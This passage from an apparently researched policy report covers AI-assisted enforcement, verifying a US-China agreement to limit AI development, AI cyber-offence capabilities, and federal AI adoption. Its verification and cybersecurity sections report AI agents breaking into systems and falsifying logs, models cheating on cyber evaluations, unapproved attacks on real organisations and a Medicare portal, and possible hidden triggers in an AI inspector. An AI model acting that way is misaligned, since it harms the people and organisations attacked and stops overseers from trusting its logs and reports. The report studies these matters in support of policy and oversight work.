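Political support affects a, the share of flags that the government acts on, which is why clearing in the Amazon could rise while the alerts continued. Staffing also limits a. If cheaper AI raises ten times as many flags and the agency can still do only 100 inspections, a falls to a tenth of its old value, and the extra flags help only if the system also ranks them well. DETER helped because it directed a limited number of officers to the right place while the tractors were still there.

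Under Robodebt, the government got around the staffing limit by making recipients do the investigating, so it could act on its flags without checking them. Current AI could make this more tempting, since a model can write the letters, read the replies and sound convincing. An agency can protect itself by checking a random sample of its flags by hand before it acts on any, and by suspending the method when appeals show that it is wrong. Both safeguards take staff time that the agency bought the system to save.

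Under the formula, every rule counts as worth enforcing. It applies equally to inspectors checking whether AI developers keep an agreement and to police looking for dissidents. A government that wants to silence its critics would benefit from accurate flags and fast action, but would see the right of appeal as an obstacle.

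## Checking compliance with an agreement to limit AI development

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want verification, meaning checks that the other was complying, because a country that held back alone could fall behind. Brazil can send its own officers to an illegal clearing in the Amazon, but the United States can't send inspectors to a Chinese data centre without China's permission.

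Verifying rules about AI is different from using AI to verify rules, though people often confuse the two. An inspector can check a rule about AI by counting the chips in a data centre, without using AI at all, while a government could check a rule about missiles by having a model search satellite images for silos. The case for optimism depends on AI being useful for checking. Most of the detailed proposals are about rules and hardware, but they matter here because an AI inspector would need much of the same hardware before anybody could trust it.

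### What inspectors would have to check

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The draft limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

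If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its peak speed, a banned run takes about 556,000 chip-hours. Under the chip limit, a single group of 16 chips would need four years to finish it. But 100 such groups, costing roughly $50 million in total, could finish in two weeks if they worked together without losing speed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training across sites with little loss. In that case, inspectors would have to watch small data centres too.

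To check compliance, inspectors would first need to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a more sophisticated method, a chip would prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

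Inspectors then have to show that the chips they found weren't used for a banned run. A data centre could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see if the results match. The aim is to leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a banned run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Since a banned run needs 556,000, inspectors must account for more than 92% of those chip-hours. Even if they accounted for 95% every month, the unexplained 5% would add up to a banned run in less than two months.

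Slowing the connections between groups of chips might be easier. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Inspectors could allow 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it would be nearly useless in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and wouldn't require inspectors to read any code.

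A country could also submit a harmless model for safety tests and then use a different one. Nvidia's chips offer a sealed mode that could run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's data. With it, inspectors could confirm that the country was using the model they had tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, and that researchers still can't measure many of the properties that matter.

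Restricting research is the hardest part. A limit on chips doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to train a better model on the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide. The draft treaty would also allow such a cluster without monitoring, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on people. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people have relevant skills. He speculates that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

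Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise the options into six layers.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip logs what it runs | Unsolved technical problems, and a rival may have made the chip |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with what the owner declared | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
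| Sensors | Inspectors check that measurements such as power use fit the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Each side spies on the other | Hard for anyone else to check |

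Baker and colleagues think that any one of these methods could verify compliance if governments built it fully, and that using them together would guard against the failure of any one. But their plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would miss a small team looking for a better training method.

### How soon could it work?

The estimates seem to conflict.

| Study | Usable now | Needs more work |
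|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Counting chips on site, whistleblowers, interviews | Most methods need years, but engineers could design and test one kind of sealed monitoring device in under two |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Governments could probably get around the chip-based layers until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on data centres would take up to five years of serious effort, and rules on AI weapons would be hard to verify even then |
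| Scher and colleagues | Enough to halt progress towards superintelligence | Tamper-resistant chips would allow fewer inspections |
| Scher | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, signed statements by staff | Monitoring what chips do needs significant research |

Scher and colleagues call their draft technically sufficient today, while Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify rules on data centres today. They differ mostly over what inspectors may see. The draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for military and intelligence work and won't let foreigners look at it. Scher and Thiergart say that more access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments could have verification sooner if they accepted less secrecy.

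These five studies are also less independent than they seem, since Aaron Scher is an author of four of them and Miles Brundage worked on both Baker's and Harack's. No one has tested the technical schemes against a government determined to cheat, so the lead times are informed guesses.

### What AI could add

AI could help by sifting evidence from outside. A secret project may leave traces in chip sales, company hiring, electricity use and scientific papers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches published research for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Models could read far more of this material, in more languages, than any team of analysts. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements because they are less reliable than the six layers. DETER worked in the Amazon because felled forest is visible from space, but eight chips in an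 office aren't, and even a better model can't detect them if the data contains no trace of them.

AI could do more inside companies that have declared their work. Scher proposes that an AI screen all the code at such companies, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents, for banned research. Another could monitor what people ask models to do. Companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be easy to add AI research to the list but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything. He considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations, with human reviewers used only when needed. Screening a company's code resembles STARA's search of San Francisco's legal code, except that a company might write its code to fool the software.

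The most ambitious idea is an AI inspector that has full access but reveals almost nothing of what it sees. Governments face a trade-off because the openness that proves compliance also exposes secrets. A human inspector who reads a company's training code will remember it afterwards, but an AI inspector's memory can be erased. Cryptography can already prove some facts without revealing the data behind them, but only when the question can be stated as an exact calculation. Whether code contains a new training method is a matter of judgement, so the inspector has to be able to read and interpret the code.

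Ilia Shumailov, Daniel Ramage and colleagues set out the general idea in a 2025 paper, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. A capable model would act as the trusted third party, with strict limits on its inputs and outputs and no memory of earlier sessions. Scher and Thiergart had earlier suggested that a mutually trusted AI could evaluate another country's models. Together with the hardware proposals, these ideas suggest a procedure for an inspection.

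1. The two governments agree on a question and a short list of permitted answers, such as "complies", "doesn't comply" and "can't tell".
2. Experts from both sides examine the inspector model, the software that runs it and the computers it runs on.
3. The inspector goes into a data centre that both sides have checked.
4. The host country gives it the code, logs and research plans.
5. The inspector gives one of the permitted answers.
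6. Both sides watch as engineers erase its memory.

Limiting an inspector's answers protects secrets better than asking for discretion. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so daily answers for a year carry at most 365 bits, enough for about 45 characters of text but far too little to leak a large model. A written explanation is riskier because, as Scher points out, the secrets of AI training are often small pieces of knowledge. One careless sentence could reveal a method that cost millions of dollars to find.

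Both governments might come to trust an AI inspector if they trained it together, or chose a model that anyone can download and study. Each could then plant fake violations in test code to see whether the inspector found them. They could also have two inspectors, one from each side, check the same material. Shulman suggested something similar for rival political parties, whose models would confirm each other's answers. If the two inspectors disagreed, people would have to investigate. This would protect against a biased inspector, but a government could obstruct the process by making its own inspector object every time.

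Scher lists several unsolved problems: making the inspector good at the job, ensuring that it doesn't try to sabotage verification, and preventing anyone from tricking it with cleverly written text. Shulman's warning about hidden triggers also applies, because a country that helped train the inspector might have taught it to ignore any file containing a certain phrase.

A company could also show an AI inspector innocent code and run something else. Inspectors would need the chip logs or network taps described earlier to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran, so an AI inspector can't replace that hardware. Even an honest company's logs may be unreliable, because its AI agents could falsify them. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan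 AI incident channel*.

Capable AI also makes it easier to cheat on an agreement. A secret project used to need many experts, any of whom might talk. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person involved has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If AI does most of the research and only ten people know, the chance falls to 10%. Scher likewise says that a project will need only computing power once models can do the research themselves. He adds that inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI researchers than to monitoring human ones.

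### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that an agreement covers 1,000 declared sites and that two of them are breaking it. An AI inspector checks every site. It detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the sites that comply. On average it raises

2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms, and 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 false ones.

Only about 16% of the alarms are true, even though the inspector is right about 99% of the time. The number of alarms is also weak evidence of whether anyone is cheating, since there would be about 12 with two violators and 10 with none.

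People would therefore still have to inspect the flagged sites, but that is much less work than inspecting every site. If a visit takes a team one week, 12 visits take 12 weeks and 1,000 visits take 19 years. The AI makes the inspections practical but can't establish who has cheated, and a government that accused its rival after every alarm would usually be wrong.

Running a second check on the flagged sites helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would leave 1.8 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, so about 95% of the remaining alarms would be true. But each violator's chance of escaping would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. And if the inspector misreads an unusual but legal piece of code, another copy of the same model will probably misread it too. A different model, a check of the chips' power records or an interview would be a better second test.

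These figures are also optimistic. The inspector's makers would measure the 95% detection rate on violations they knew about, and a government trying to hide something would practise evading the inspector first. If detection fell to 50%, one alarm in eleven would be true. Undeclared sites wouldn't be among the 1,000, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a ban on research.

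False alarms are especially harmful in this field because a human visit exposes the secrets that the AI inspector was meant to protect. Ten innocent laboratories would have to admit human inspectors in every round of checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. To follow an AI that recommended a dozen such visits in its first round, governments would have to do something they have avoided for almost 30 years.

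### A letter, a proposal and a hotline

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support verification. They wanted an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies were close to fully automating their own research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should therefore be able to slow it down.

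The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the letter. It found some evidence for the claim about automation, but judged that the other two claims rested more on qualitative arguments. IFP recommends preparing so that the government could later set risk thresholds and, if a company crossed one, encourage that company to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. It doesn't recommend slowing AI research now.

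Several of IFP's 23 recommendations are about verification. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build test hardware and a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists would pay for prizes, two research agencies would fund new methods, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year. IFP also wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

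Companies have begun testing equipment to check compliance. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps and reruns of declared jobs to check a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot is very small compared with a data centre of tens of thousands of chips, but it can show whether the method works at all. Amodo would benefit if governments bought such systems. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

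Diplomacy on AI has moved faster than the engineering needed to check compliance, mostly because the diplomacy has been less ambitious. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favoured the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That is a sensible reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China a reason to say little.

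In September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House and State Council texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly the same, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for it. The governments promised another exchange in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected the countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

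Governments can use the incident channel to warn each other only about accidents they know of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents justified a warning. The United States hasn't finished the first step. IFP says that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. Bills that would require such reports are still before Congress.

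Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, the leaders agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but Chinese state media did report Xi saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

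This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule, but it would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rank rules on AI weapons last, with limited prospects for verification even after five years of work. A general could have a person press a button to approve whatever the software recommended, and an inspector would struggle to tell this from a real decision. The agreement may still be worth having, since neither government gains much from an accidental war, but at present it depends on trust.

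### Is technology or politics the limit?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without learning how the warheads worked. Nobody has a comparable instrument to tell whether an AI model is dangerous, so on this view governments that wanted a strict agreement couldn't check the part that matters most.

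Others blame politics. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet territory held up arms control for much of the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Scher and colleagues think the political will for the treaty they propose doesn't exist yet.

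Events in 2026 support the political explanation. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That same week, his government tightened the rules on advanced chips, and Bessent described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. One Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants to ban superintelligence, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* think the election result leaves Trump less able to deliver what he promises Xi.

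The chip restrictions make verification easier in some ways and harder in others. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. Security features in American chips can't monitor computers without those chips. If China succeeds, each side will have to inspect chips that the other designed and made.

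Politics now limits verification more than technology does. Governments could begin counting chips and interviewing researchers without new technology, but none has offered to let a rival do so. This is partly the familiar problem of competence and will, but better tools could also change what governments are willing to do. A leader who refuses an inspection that would expose military secrets might accept one that returned only a yes or no. Harack and colleagues give a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of agreements that leaders would consider.

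Politics can also change much faster than hardware, for example after a serious accident. If work on verifying data centres began in earnest now and took the full five years, it would finish in about 2031. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. Those leaders may be wrong. AI engineers might also shorten the work on verification, though somebody would still have to make the devices and install them in thousands of buildings. If the two governments wanted an agreement before the equipment was ready, they would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

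## Finding software flaws before attackers do

A model that can find flaws in a program can help both the people who maintain the program and anyone who wants to break into it. Cybersecurity is therefore the most direct test of the optimistic argument, because the capability that endangers government systems could also protect them. The result depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, given how fast each can use it.

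Governments probably can't have the helpful kinds of AI without also getting AI that is skilled at cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks this skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. AISI is the government body that tests frontier models, often before their release.

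### What the models could do by late 2026

Some of AISI's tests are narrow tasks that each require a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well, scoring 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6% in the comparison reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

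AISI also estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, those rates give 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The tests had become too easy to tell, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

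The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
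| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contains no deliberate way in, and its security is stronger, as AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median successful run cost $168.

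AISI got these results with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Some of AISI's scores may also be too high, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

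Results were more modest in a test on real systems, which the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is nevertheless the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

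### Who could use the models first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The participants were the Linux Foundation, large companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and expected them to share what they learned.

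Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release that month after searching its code with an early version of the model. It was unusually well placed to do this because it controls the code and can send updates to its users automatically. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99% of the flaws it had found across all the software it had examined were still unrepaired. The programme had only just begun and maintainers needed time, but finding flaws had already become much faster than fixing them.

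The companies that received access run much of the technology that governments use, so departments benefit from the repairs whether or not they have the model. But nobody outside government is likely to repair the software that departments built for their own use. That April, American news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and benefits from flaws in other countries' software, was using Mythos Preview. They also reported that CISA, the agency that helps civilian departments protect their networks, had no access.

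OpenAI followed in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that ordinary models had been refusing many defenders' requests. Developers often can't tell from a request to find a flaw whether the person intends to fix it, so they have to vet the customer instead. That favours large, well-known organisations over a small town's IT department.

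Using these models for defence also carries risks. In July AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes on its own research platform, the kind of use optimists hope for. But it also disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unapproved attack on the software supply chain, the shared software that other programs depend on. AISI has more experience testing dangerous models than almost any other government body, so a typical ministry would probably be worse at controlling them.

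### How long the lead lasts

Defenders' early access to a model is valuable only until attackers have a similar one. A company can monitor the users of a model that runs on its own computers, and it can withdraw the model. It can do neither with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

In July 2026 AISI tested two leading open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as the time defenders have to prepare. A full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

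Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shows how much the gap depends on the measure. The US testing body CAISI evaluated it jointly with AISI (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It was released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete that range, and its developer later published the weights. On average, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never developed an attack that took full control, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

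Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for attacks on weak networks but may be too short for the most difficult work. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI says open-weight models may match the Astra models in 2027. Four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026 is January to April 2027.

Attackers may not need to wait that long, because they can try to get past a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, OpenAI could notice the attempts and restrict the account, and a single answer is far from a completed attack.

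### How long repairs take

Governments are slow to repair even known flaws. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, normally within two weeks of CISA listing them. Few organisations are that quick. In its 2024 annual study of security breaches, Verizon reported how many flaws on CISA's list organisations of all kinds had left open after a repair became available.

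| Days after the repair became available | Share still open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 85% |
| 60 | 47% |
| 180 | 20% |
| 365 | 8% |

Defenders' lead over attackers has to cover finding a flaw, writing the repair and installing it. If the lead is four months and the first two steps take two months, organisations have about 60 days to install the repair. At the pace Verizon reports, 47% of the flaws would still be open when attackers catch up. With a seven-month lead and one month for the first two steps, 20% would still be open.

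A government can also receive a fix in time and not install it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and the WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, although the health service's own technology body had told them to install the fix.

Old systems are a bigger problem because sometimes nobody can repair them. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in January 2025 that departments were using at least 228 outdated systems and that the government didn't know how vulnerable they were. Haigh advises repairing flaws "within hours, not days" and taking offline any old system that its owners can't scan, repair or monitor. That would be safe, but if the system pays people's benefits, it could interrupt their payments.

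### Attacks on governments in autumn 2026

Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks within a few weeks of each other.

- **The European Commission** detected one on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which were working again by 19 November.
- **Canada** discovered on 25 November that someone had breached its online system for export permits, which it restored three days later.
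- **Britain** had to take some welfare and pensions services offline in late November.

WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada didn't link its breach to the others. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from organisations paying more attention to AI after the Commission's announcement, and a government that has just been breached may prefer to blame a frightening new technology. But the reports are consistent with the trend in AISI's tests.

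The attackers don't seem to have needed the most capable models. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that those who attacked the Commission used ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. The Canadian government said that many of the flaws were well known and that AI was helping attackers find and use them faster. The lead of four to seven months gives no protection here, because it only delays attackers' access to stronger models, and weaker ones can exploit an old flaw that nobody has fixed.

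In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, also blames years of neglect. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of a genuine account. A model that searches code for flaws does little to prevent attacks that use stolen passwords.

### The Medicare portal

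In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of this in September, about three months later. This delay was about three-quarters as long as the shortest estimate of the defenders' lead over attackers.

One portal doesn't show how secure a whole government is. The delay in telling Australia matters more than the access, because a department that doesn't know about a breach can't close the gap, check what else was exposed or warn the people affected. Australia was relatively fortunate, since a criminal group or foreign spy agency with the same access would have had no reason to tell anyone. The case suggests that governments need to be able to detect AI agents on their own systems, because they can't count on the agent's developer to tell them promptly.

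Reporting rules would still help. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But organisations can report only the attacks they have noticed, and in cases like the Australian one the developer may know first. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly.

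### Which side gains

Optimists about defence argue that a program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who can search all of it cheaply can eventually remove most of them. Defenders also have the source code, can check new software before anyone uses it, and have had the best AI models before attackers. Pessimists answer that an attacker needs only one flaw, and that the defender has to repair every copy of a program without breaking the services that depend on it.

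The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that, since Mythos Preview found more the longer it ran, defenders must spend more on discovering flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Defenders have an advantage if they share the cost. Ten thousand councils that use the same program can split the cost of a single search, while a ministry that wrote its own program must pay for the whole search itself.

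Spending on discovery is not enough, though, because defenders also have to make the repairs. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, x the chance that attackers find any one of them, d the chance that defenders find it, and s the share of the defenders' discoveries that they repair in time. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws that attackers can use is, on average,

N × x × (1 − d × s).

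Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has 10 flaws, x is 0.3, d is 0.9 and s is 0.5. Attackers can use 1.65 flaws on average. A better model that raised d to 0.99 would reduce this only to about 1.5. Keeping the original model but repairing 95% of the discovered flaws in time would reduce it to about 0.4. The Indian tax department had the same problem with fake firms.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can fix the ones attackers would have found. An older model in attackers' hands is then less dangerous to a government that has already searched with a newer one and made the repairs. This benefit disappears if attackers get the better model first, or if the government leaves the flaws it finds unfixed.

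Defenders should therefore gain most in software with an active owner, many users and automatic updates, such as browsers and large cloud services. Attackers should gain most against old or one-off systems, including industrial equipment in the energy sector that was not designed to be connected to the internet. Governments use both kinds, but more of the second than most technology companies do. So far, capable AI has probably increased the danger to governments faster than it has improved their defences. The weak form of the optimistic claim can still be true, because a government that searches its systems with these models is safer than one that doesn't.

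Governments can cut repair times quickly without a frontier model. The British government said in early 2026 that a central service, which scans public bodies' systems and tells them what to fix, had cut the typical time to repair one serious class of flaw from about 50 days to eight. The flaws were in the records that direct people to government websites, which are easier to correct than an old benefits system. Even so, an eight-day repair fits comfortably within a four-month lead, while a 50-day repair leaves little time to find the flaw and write the fix.

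## How quickly the United States government has adopted AI

Whether AI raises the capacity of a whole government depends on how many offices use it (the share a in the break-even example) and how soon. In April 2025 Vaintrob argued that the US federal government was behind private companies in adopting AI and would probably fall further behind. More than a year of evidence is now available to check that forecast.

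### Why Vaintrob expected the gap to grow

When Vaintrob wrote, private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were buying relatively little.

She blamed obstacles that are mostly older than AI. One is pay. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, puts the median software engineer's pay in the AI industry above $500,000 a year. The top salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Buying software is also slow. The Pentagon must label its money as research, procurement or maintenance, but AI companies do all three at once, and purchases can stall for months over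 the label. Old computer systems don't connect easily to new tools. Officials also have little reason to experiment, because failure can damage their careers and success rarely helps them.

Legal requirements also slow adoption. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may wait six to nine months for approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

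Companies are under more pressure than the government to use AI, since a competitor may put them out of business. Vaintrob also expected firms that use AI well to earn money and gain experience that make further adoption easier. She acknowledged that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority, or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

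She worried about two outcomes. In one, the government never catches up. It can't follow what AI companies are doing, and the few offices that use AI gradually take over responsibilities from those that don't. In the other, it waits until a crisis or a sudden change of priorities and then automates in a hurry, with little time for testing and with models more powerful and dangerous than today's. She recommended adopting AI early and steadily, while preparing teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice.

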